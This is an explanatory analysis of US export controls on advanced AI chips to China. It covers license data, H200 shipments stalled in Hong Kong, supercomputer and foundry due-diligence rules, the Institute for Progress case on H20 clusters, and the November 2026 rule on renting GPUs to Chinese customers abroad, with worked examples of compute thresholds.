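BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, but the applications turned out to be very large. On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under export control law to publish normally confidential licensing data. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

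Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. Those four companies account for less than a third of the total. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. Applications for the rest may have been refused, withdrawn or left pending.

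All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the January conditions rule out military end users. The two categories come from different laws, and the EAR define a military end user by what it is and does, so being on the Pentagon's list doesn't determine whether a company is one. Some of the approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals therefore don't prove that BIS ignored its own conditions, but they show that two parts of the US government treat the same companies very differently.

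In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which requires its own approval for imports and wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology.

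China approved its first deliveries of H200 chips in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The two governments' conditions are hard to satisfy together, because Washington's policy favours buyers inside China and presumes denial of licences for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere.

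Hong Kong offers a partial workaround because US export law treats it as part of China, while Beijing controls what crosses from there into the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

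Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it comes to only $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, which is closer to what several companies would hold at 10,000 each. Few chips had arrived before July, so earlier sales can't easily explain the difference. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

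Sellers, buyers and both governments can therefore use very different numbers for the same trade. Companies asked for 3.4 million chips, the US government allowed 879,868, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. None of these figures shows how many chips are running in Chinese data centres.

### Ways around the licence

Some buyers have obtained restricted chips by buying them in places where no licence was needed. Until November 2026, the enforced rules on destination and ownership allowed a company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent to buy H200s without a licence. Buying the chips did not in itself break any rule, but sending them on to China without permission would, as would lying about who they were for.

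A sale that needs no licence produces no application, so officials may not hear of the buyer until after the chips have left. When a licence is needed, the exporter has to name the parties in advance, and several agencies can check those names against intelligence that the seller has never seen. The five-country requirement lets agencies make these checks on sales that previously went ahead without them.

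The House Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, said the licence applications it published included requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. A front is a business that poses as an ordinary trader or customer while acting for somebody else. Appearing in a licence application does not prove that a company smuggled anything or that Nvidia had reason to suspect it. But if the committee's suspicion is right, these companies were taking part in openly declared, licensed trade, and the controls on unlicensed trade would not have caught them.

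Licensed trade can also make diversion harder to detect. Once some H200s are legally in China, finding one in a Chinese data centre is no longer evidence of smuggling by itself. An investigator has to match the chip to a licence and check that the company using it is the one BIS approved. The January conditions require a laboratory certificate for each shipment, but not a public register of the chips and their users.

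The exclusion for American companies creates a different weakness, because a buyer in Singapore now has a reason to claim falsely that its ultimate parent is American and no licence is needed. Before November 2026, such a claim would have gained the buyer little. The exporter has to establish that the parent is American, and its report to BIS at least leaves a record that officials can check later.

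Corporate records may reveal that a buyer has a parent in Shenzhen, and the November rule calls for checks on direct and indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. It is much harder for a seller to detect a buyer that really is headquartered in Singapore but intends to pass the chips on. Before November, for example, a seller who looked only at the address of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, would have found no reason to apply for a licence.

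BIS can impose civil penalties even on an exporter who did not know that a sale needed a licence, and the maximum is at least twice the value of the transaction. Criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison. These penalties give a seller who is unsure who owns a buyer a strong reason to apply for a licence or turn down the order, but only if the seller expects somebody to check.

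## What if a company is hired to design or build the system?

A customer who doesn't know how to assemble a supercomputer can hire a company that does. A contractor can be very useful by planning the network, power supply and cooling, even if it doesn't sell any restricted chips.

The EAR mainly control items, which can be goods, software or technology, and an engineer's labour is not an item. The legal treatment of a contract therefore depends on what the contractor hands over during the work and, in a few cases, on whether the contractor is American.

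| What the contractor provides | What it is in law | What the controls apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, servers, network and cooling equipment | Goods | Each item, according to its code, destination, user and use |
| The system's architecture, as drawings, specifications or advice | Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | A service, often with spare parts (goods) and manuals (technology) | The parts and manuals, and the labour only in a few cases |
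| A processor design | Technology | The design files |
| Programs for designing chips | Software | The program, according to the chip and where it will be made |
| Manufacture of a customer's chip | A service that produces goods | The finished chips, when the foundry ships them |

A single contract can involve goods, technology and services. If a company installs 500 servers in Chengdu, the servers are goods, the plan for connecting them may be technology, and bolting the racks to the floor is a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology broadly enough to include what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Changing the design of an existing item creates a new item with its own technology, so an engineer who adapts a standard server to a customer's building may produce information that needs its own classification. However, the EAR exclude published information, so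 an engineer can explain textbook methods of cooling a data hall to anybody.

### When a cluster becomes a supercomputer

The strictest rule for builders applies only to supercomputers, defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Theoretical capacity is the sum of the processors' peak speeds, which is higher than any speed the machine reaches in practice. China's Sunway TaihuLight runs at 93 petaflops, according to *High Performance Computing*, but its theoretical peak is about 125, so it exceeds the 64-bit threshold.

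The volume can include the empty floor space between racks and, in a multi-storey building, adjacent floors. The volume limit probably works as a test of density. A data centre much larger than 41,600 cubic feet still contains a supercomputer if any 41,600 cubic feet of it holds a connected system with enough capacity. The limit excludes computing power spread thinly across a site.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a supercomputer typically has thousands of closely coupled processor cores connected in parallel and needs cooling. It defines a "system" as any combination of equipment, parts or software that operate together to perform a function. Neither gives a test for whether two groups of servers in the same building are one system or two.

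### The supercomputer end-use rule

China's National University of Defense Technology built the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 for other organisations to operate. It used American circuit boards and processors, including general-purpose processors that were on ordinary sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the machines went to national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, and the US government believes they are used in nuclear explosive work.

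BIS responded to this kind of project in October 2022 with section 744.23 of the EAR. The section's supercomputer provision first covered machines in China and now also covers those in Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a listed item when it has knowledge that the item is destined for a supercomputer in one of those places.

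The list in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* includes encryption equipment and some powerful computers. Its most important entries are 3A991 for ordinary chips and 4A994 for ordinary computers. Entry 3A991 includes any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second, a speed that many recent laptop processors exceed. BIS controls items under both entries for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters normally need a licence only for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

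A distributor can therefore send these chips to Shanghai for office computers without a licence, but it needs a licence if it knows they will go into a supercomputer there. The list omits the advanced chips in entry 3A090, which already need a licence for China whatever their use.

The rule applies to items for developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing a supercomputer. It also applies one step earlier in the supply chain, so an American company needs a licence to sell chips to a board maker in Vietnam if it knows that the boards will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

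The Bureau of Industry and Security said that many supercomputer components based on American technology are made abroad, so it wrote a separate foreign direct product rule to cover them. Under this rule, a part made in Taiwan can become subject to the Export Administration Regulations because its maker knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

No licence exception covers these sales. For example, an exporter can ordinarily use an exception to send replacement parts for equipment it sold legally, but not for a supercomputer in China. The owner of a supercomputer built there before October 2022 may therefore be unable to replace failed processors with American ones.

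BIS presumes denial for most licence applications. Under the 2025 text, it presumes approval if the customer is headquartered in the United States or an allied country and no Chinese company owns a majority of it. A German car maker, for example, could expect a licence for a supercomputer at its Shanghai design office. BIS decides applications case by case when a foreign product outside American control would do the same job.

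BIS predicted in 2022 that its supercomputer controls would bring in only five more licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on advanced chips. It seems to have expected suppliers to turn down supercomputer projects rather than apply for a licence. That makes the rule hard to assess, because BIS receives no application whether a supplier refused an order or nobody investigated its purpose.

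BIS can also settle the question of a company's knowledge by telling it that sales to a particular customer need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in a supercomputer. Officials may give this notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that hasn't received a notice still has to follow the rule.

The supercomputer provision lists only hardware, which leaves a gap for contractors. It covers listed parts sent for installation or repair but doesn't prohibit the work itself. An engineer who flies to Wuxi without parts and reconnects Chinese-made servers has exported nothing under this provision. It also doesn't cover drawings, or pumps and chillers that don't match a listed code. Other controls may apply to the drawings, particularly if they concern servers with advanced AI chips. But a customer that already has enough processors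 could hire extensive expert help without triggering the supercomputer rule.

### Limits on work by Americans

A "US person" may need a licence to do work for certain military purposes, even if they supply only labour. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, some refugees, companies organised under American law along with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated in another country isn't a US person under this definition, although its American employees are.

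Under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), US persons need a licence to support work on nuclear explosive devices, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons, with some variation by country. They also need one to support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist these activities, even if no American product is involved.

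These restrictions do not mention supercomputers. The university laboratory in China that works on both car crashes and missiles might hire an American engineer to design the cooling for a cluster of Chinese processors. The work needs no licence under this section if the engineer knows only about the crash research, but it needs one if the engineer learns that the laboratory will also simulate missile parts. BIS will refuse the licence if the help would make a material contribution to the missile work. A German colleague who works from Munich and supplies nothing subject to the EAR needs no American licence in either case.

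In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a stricter rule for chip factories because military-civil fusion makes restricted uses hard to recognise. Americans need a licence to ship or service certain foreign-made items for advanced chip production in China, whether or not they know of any military use. The requirement does not apply to clerical work. BIS later also exempted individual Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries, provided that their employer is not majority-owned by a company from China or another D:5 country.

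The same argument would apply to supercomputers, because their builders are just as likely to be told only about the civilian part of a project. BIS chose instead to control the hardware that goes into the machine.

### Did Chinese H20 clusters break the rule?

The supercomputer rule became part of a public dispute in April 2025 because of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just below the thresholds in 3A090. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that many H20 sales to China were probably illegal anyway. The H20 falls under 3A991 or 4A994, so exporting it to China for a supercomputer requires a licence. According to IFP, Tencent had probably already built such a machine with H20s, and the AI company DeepSeek had probably built one with the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip made for China.

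IFP began with an order. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly asked for at least $16 billion worth of H20s, which comes to about 1.33 million chips at $12,000 each. IFP then divided 200 petaflops by the H20's speed to find how many chips make a supercomputer. It used the chip's speed in TF32, a number format that Nvidia developed for AI. The H20 is slower in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the choice of format changes the results:

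| | With TF32 (IFP's choice) | With standard 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one H20, in trillion operations a second | 74 | 44 |
| Chips needed to reach 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Space they occupy in IFP's layout, in cubic feet | 15,295 | about 25,000 |
| Separate clusters needed to keep 1.33 million chips below the limit | 494 | 294 |

IFP assumed eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, so the first column requires 338 servers in 85 racks. IFP's layout has two rows of racks with aisles and takes up a space 19 feet wide, 115 feet long and 7 feet high, which is well below 41,600 cubic feet.

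On either set of figures, three companies would have had to divide their chips among hundreds of small clusters to avoid building a supercomputer. IFP considered this unlikely because large clusters train AI models more efficiently. A company determined to comply could do it, but nobody had reported that these companies were trying to.

The choice of number format matters much more for DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. An H800 performs about 67 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, so the cluster reaches about 137 petaflops, below the limit. In TF32, each chip performs about 495 trillion operations a second, so the cluster reaches about 1,013 petaflops, five times the limit.

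TF32 takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. The EAR refer to "single-precision (32-bit)" capacity, and engineers normally use "single precision" for the standard format. On that reading, the 32-bit capacity of DeepSeek's cluster was legal. IFP's reading also has some logic, since these chips would do much of their 32-bit AI work in TF32, but the definition doesn't mention TF32.

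The case against Tencent rests on how long it would have needed to train a model called Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 2,700 H20s can perform at most about 4 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second, so it would need 101 days at full speed. Real clusters run below full speed, so IFP assumed Tencent used between 40 and 90 percent of capacity and estimated that a cluster below the limit would have taken four to nine months. IFP thought it unlikely that Tencent had waited so long.

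With standard 32-bit arithmetic, a legal cluster could have had about 4,500 chips and finished in roughly two to five months, a more ordinary length for a training run. Tencent hasn't disclosed how long it took. IFP pointed out that DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months, but DeepSeek's chips were more than six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The evidence that Tencent used H20s at all comes partly from its published instructions for fine-tuning the model, a much smaller job than the original training. IFP also cites an outside analysis of the training.

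The volume limit is a smaller obstacle to IFP's argument, but it still matters. If a data hall could power only two servers in each rack, the cluster would take up about twice the space. It would still count as a supercomputer using the TF32 figures (about 31,000 cubic feet), but not using the standard ones (about 51,000). IFP acknowledged that the definition doesn't specify whether cooling equipment counts or how much empty floor to include.

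It is also unclear how much of a data centre counts as a single system. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange results and clearly operate together. But Chinese companies bought the H20 largely for inference, which means running finished models. A chatbot company can put a separate copy of its model on each server, and the servers then exchange little data. A hall of 5,000 chips used this way could be one system that runs a chatbot, or more than 600 systems, one per server. The phrase "operate together to perform a function" can support either view, while BIS's description of "closely coupled" cores favours the second. That view may be the best defence for companies that used their H20s mainly to answer customers' questions.

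Even if Tencent built a supercomputer, Nvidia broke the rule only if it had knowledge of that use when it exported the chips. IFP argued that the size of the new order was a warning sign and that BIS's guidance required Nvidia to investigate before shipping. It added that a company can be liable for what its employees know, even if they are not senior. The argument about order size is persuasive for 1.33 million chips, but less so for earlier sales, when a buyer might have ordered a few thousand chips at a time for several sites. Tencent could be in a worse position than Nvidia, because changing the use of chips already in China can be an in-country transfer that needs its own licence.

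IFP recommended that BIS use its power to inform Nvidia that the sales needed a licence. Alternatively, BIS could send a letter listing the warning signs, which wouldn't stop the sales but would make it hard for Nvidia to claim ignorance. Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20. IFP presented this as official confirmation that the exports violated the supercomputer rule. But to impose such a requirement, BIS only has to find an unacceptable risk of future use in a supercomputer. Its decision supports IFP's concern about the new order but doesn't show whether Tencent or DeepSeek had broken the rule.

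### Hiring someone to design or make the processor

A customer that can't buy the processors it wants can have its own designed and manufactured. The designers usually work with American software and send the finished design to a foundry as a set of files.

Section 744.23 requires a licence to supply design software when the supplier knows that somebody will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The requirement depends on where the factory is. If a Chinese company uses the same software to design a chip that TSMC will make in Taiwan, this provision doesn't apply.

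The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the design files. Technology for producing an advanced AI chip needs a licence to leave China if a company headquartered there developed it with certain American software. A Shanghai company that used such software therefore needs a US licence to send its own chip design to a factory in Taiwan. BIS justified this by pointing to earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese organisations had ended up supporting China's military.

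American officials can't easily make a company in Shanghai apply for a licence, so in practice the requirement puts pressure on the foundry. BIS advised companies that receive such design files to confirm that the sender had a licence. If the sender didn't have one, the EAR prohibit anyone from doing anything further with the files, including making the chip.

Export controls on foundries work only if the foundry knows what it is making and for whom. The Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies from TSMC, according to IFP. Each Huawei Ascend 910C AI chip contains two dies, so the supply was enough for about a million chips. IFP noted that Chinese factories could not produce such dies at scale. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

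The quantity compares with the 1.33 million H20s in the order that IFP wanted BIS to stop. The controls on finished chips did not prevent the transfer, because the chips Huawei received were made to a customer's design and had never been on sale.

### The foundry due diligence rule

Since the end of January 2025, foundries have had to presume that the advanced logic chips they make are restricted. BIS (2025) explained that foundries had trouble checking customers' performance claims because a chip's speed is difficult to work out from its design files. Some contracts prohibited foundries from analysing those files.

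A customer could also divide the work by ordering a die that looked too small to be restricted, then hiring a separate packaging company to combine it with other parts into a chip above the thresholds. BIS also acknowledged that some chips met the thresholds with fewer than the 50 billion transistors mentioned in its earlier guidance, so that guidance had not helped foundries with those chips.

Foundries used to rely largely on the customer's description of a chip unless something looked wrong. Now any logic chip made with roughly the 16-nanometre process or a newer one is presumed to be a restricted data-centre chip, and it needs a licence wherever such a chip would. BIS based the rule on facts that are easier to check. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can find out the transistor count by working with the packaging company.

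A foundry can overcome the presumption through a low transistor count or the designer's status as approved or authorised. BIS created the authorised category as a temporary status so that ordinary business could continue while it vetted companies. A designer can qualify if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a listed country, most of which are allies, is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and has no ultimate parent there. It must also give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passes to BIS. Under the original schedule, designers had to apply for full approval to remain authorised after 13 April 2026, and would lose authorised status 180 days after applying. BIS later extended the application deadline to the end of 2026.

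This arrangement's weakness is that a shell company can also have an address in Taiwan and hide its real owner. But it would have to put its name and details in a report to BIS and eventually apply to a committee of several government departments. Huawei's suppliers had dealt with a foundry without any such checks.

The packaging route did less to identify the customer. If an approved packaging company confirmed that a chip had few enough transistors, the foundry could ship it for a designer that BIS had never vetted. A transistor count can show that one die is probably too small to be a restricted chip, but not who will receive the dies or what they will build with them.

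In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the options for overcoming the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. It said it wanted more oversight of companies that use chip factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that it depends on both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Moving a design office from Shenzhen to Singapore is therefore no longer enough to keep all the options open.

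The change worries manufacturers. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back the fast track through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries to obtain advanced chips. Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies had used the fast track to process orders from foreign designers quickly, and could now lose some of that work. A genuine start-up in Singapore with a small, harmless chip faces the same obstacle as a shell company, at least until BIS approves the start-up or the foundry gets a licence.

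## Does renting computing power abroad count as an export?

A company in Shanghai that rents GPUs in Jakarta uses the hardware without receiving it. BIS has treated this as a service rather than an export since 2009, and it has not fully abandoned that view. But since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

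### Why cloud services fell outside the rules

In a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written reply to a question about how the rules apply), BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud service, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore give remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the same machines would have required a licence.

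BIS applied similar reasoning to software, where the customer also benefits from an item without receiving it. A company could keep a program on an American server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The distinction between renting out computing power and exporting hardware mattered less in 2009 than it does now. Amazon only began renting out GPUs in late 2010, and BIS did not restrict AI chips as a class until October 2022. After that, a Chinese company could legally rent an H100, but a supplier needed a licence to sell it one.

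An American cloud company still could not knowingly support missile work in China, because the restrictions on US persons cover services as well as goods. In May 2025, BIS also warned hardware suppliers that they might need a licence to sell to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that it would train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that knew only that the cloud provider's customer was a Chinese chatbot company could still sell the hardware.

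In *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, Parekh (2026) argues that Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Malaysia was mostly a system that the US government chose, and for good reasons. Renting lets the provider cut off a barred customer, but only if the provider knows who the customer is, and the law gave foreign providers little reason to find out.

### Proposals to identify customers or control access

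In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering both orders. It would have required American providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still not final when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the original basis for the reports on AI training, but not for the identity checks.

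*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed a scheme aimed more directly at AI, modeled on the requirement that banks verify who their customers are. Providers would check and report only customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, and the government would adjust that amount as AI developed. Egan and Heim argued that this could be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time.

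An American identity rule would do little about a Malaysian company that owns its servers and does not resell an American service. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS require licences for remote access even when there is no shipment or transfer of hardware to control.

The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. The House passed another version in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it as pending legislation. This version will also expire if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

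### Nvidia servers in Indonesia

The best-known rental deal became public in November 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported on Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, so the order came to about 2,300 chips. Indosat had lined up INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, as the customer that would use them.

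The seller was Aivres, a server maker in California. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres, but Aivres was American and not on the list itself. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and followed US export rules.

INF Tech could not have bought the servers for its own offices in Shanghai without a licence, which BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial. Its arrangement with Indosat was much harder to call illegal. The chips went to Indonesia, where BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement. The headquarters rule applied to companies that received chips, but INF Tech received only a service. The supercomputer rule applied to machines in China and other D:5 countries, so it did not cover one in Jakarta. BIS's warning of May 2025 applied only where there was knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and the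 report did not show that anyone had such knowledge.

Investigators had two facts to examine. First, Hong Kong's CK Hutchison and Qatar's Ooredoo jointly control Indosat, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, though shared control does not clearly give Indosat a Chinese ultimate parent. Second, Indosat bought the servers with INF Tech in mind. A lawyer could argue that INF Tech was the real recipient, but that is hard to reconcile with BIS's own opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export.

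Similar arrangements became common in Malaysia. Parekh notes that large data centres there became a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

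### What section 744.24 requires

BIS added section 744.24, an end-use control like the supercomputer rule, to the EAR in November 2026. The licence covers the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chips, not the rental. News summaries such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) nevertheless describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position but not entirely overturned it.

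A supplier can work through the rule in the following order.

The section covers chips in entry 3A090, computers in entry 4A090, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or chips below the 3A090 thresholds, such as Nvidia's H20.

American chips stay covered after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own server. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made goods that contain a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that anyone who knows of the restricted use can't rely on that exemption here.

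The section applies when a data centre anywhere abroad provides computing power to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Access can be indirect, so Chinese customers who buy through a reseller in Singapore still count.

The Chinese customers, together with any from Macau and other D:5 countries, must get more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined score of the chips that serve them. Linked data centres count as one. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole.

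The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show each user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion helps Chinese retailers and social media companies with many users abroad, but it depends on what the GPUs are used for, which a provider often cannot see. A customer can switch the same GPUs from ranking videos to training a chatbot within a day.

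A data centre that had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips may gain some later. If their use exceeds the threshold, the change is an in-country transfer that needs a licence. The owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must apply for it, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

**Existing services.** A data centre that was already above the threshold before 19 November 2026 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it must stop the service or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This is milder than the penalties for an ordinary violation, perhaps because a data centre that continues an old service arguably makes no new transfer.

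BIS reviews licence applications under the section case by case. This treats rental more favourably than ownership, as the different ways for a Chinese company to use H200s in Germany or the United States show:

| Arrangement | Does the supply of the chips need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The company's German subsidiary buys 1,000 | Yes. BIS presumes denial. |
| The company rents 1,000 from a German data centre | Yes, if the supplier has knowledge. BIS reviews case by case. |
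| The company rents 700 from a German data centre with no other Chinese customers | No |
| The company rents 1,000 from a data centre in Virginia | Apparently not |

The last row follows from the wording of the rule, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips that stay in Virginia undergo none of these. The identity checks that the United States proposed in 2024 would have covered this customer, and the Remote Access Security Act could too.

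### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to reach the threshold, with a total of 12,000,656. It takes far fewer newer chips. Each GPU in a GB200 rack can perform about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000.

| Chip | TPP of each chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
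| GB200's Blackwell GPU | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 214 |

INF Tech's 32 racks total about 92,000,000 TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Without a licence, a data centre could use at most four such racks to serve Chinese customers. If INF Tech is still using all the servers in Jakarta, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February to keep providing them.

The threshold is low compared with the largest data centres. Servers for 757 H100s draw about one megawatt, while some AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. BIS says it set the threshold at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models.

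DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough test of that claim. The company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model on 2,048 H800s, a cluster at 2.7 times the threshold. On 757 H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H800s, the same work would take about five months instead of two. A company could therefore train a model like V3, released in December 2024, without exceeding the threshold. Today's leading models take far more computing power to train, and few developers would wait the years it would take on a cluster of this size.

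TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more than 300 times as much computation as one that rents 800 for a day, but only the second rental exceeds the threshold.

### A data centre with several Chinese customers

Suppose that a French company runs a data centre near Paris and rents out H100s to five customers:

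| Customer | H100s | TPP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer in Shanghai | 350 | 5,541,200 | Yes |
| Irish subsidiary of a games company in Shenzhen | 250 | 3,958,000 | Yes, because of its parent |
| Belgian reseller that serves only companies in Beijing | 200 | 3,166,400 | Yes, as indirect access |
| Online retailer in Hangzhou, for product recommendations | 500 | 7,916,000 | No, because of its purpose |
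| Bank in Japan | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | No |

The first three customers together use 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP, so the data centre is over the threshold, although none of them comes close to it alone. To work this out, the French company would have to know about the games company's parent and the reseller's customers. Without the reseller, the total would be 9,499,200 TPP. If the retailer later used its chips to train a chatbot, those chips would count too, and the total would rise to 20,581,600 TPP.

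This calculation adds the customers together. Morrison Foerster also describes the threshold as a limit on total access at a data centre or across linked ones. BIS's introduction is less consistent, referring in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country and in another to power for "companies". If BIS counted each customer separately, the French data centre would need no licence. Adding them together seems closer to the word "aggregate" and to the rule's purpose, since one Chinese company could otherwise avoid the threshold by renting through several affiliates.

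Shared machines make the total harder to calculate, because cloud companies often keep their GPUs in a common pool and software assigns each job to whichever chips are free. If the pool has 3,000 H100s, Chinese customers might use 300 on average and 900 at the busiest hour, and have access to all 3,000 in principle. Those counts give 4.7 million, 14.2 million and 47.5 million TPP respectively, and only the first is below the threshold.

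Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity among the main issues for public comment. It also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. That would make the total easy to calculate, but operators pool machines to keep expensive chips busy, so separate machines would probably sit idle more often.

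### Was past rental legal?

Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about earlier rental deals "significant but contestable". If those deals already required a licence, companies that relied on the 2009 opinion to rent chips to Chinese customers could face penalties for deals they thought were lawful.

The government could base that argument on a sentence in BIS's introduction, which says that suppliers already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries and calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. Indosat's purchase might have needed a licence in 2025 if "for" covers chips that a data centre buys with a particular Chinese customer in mind, but it did not if "for" covers only chips that a Chinese company receives.

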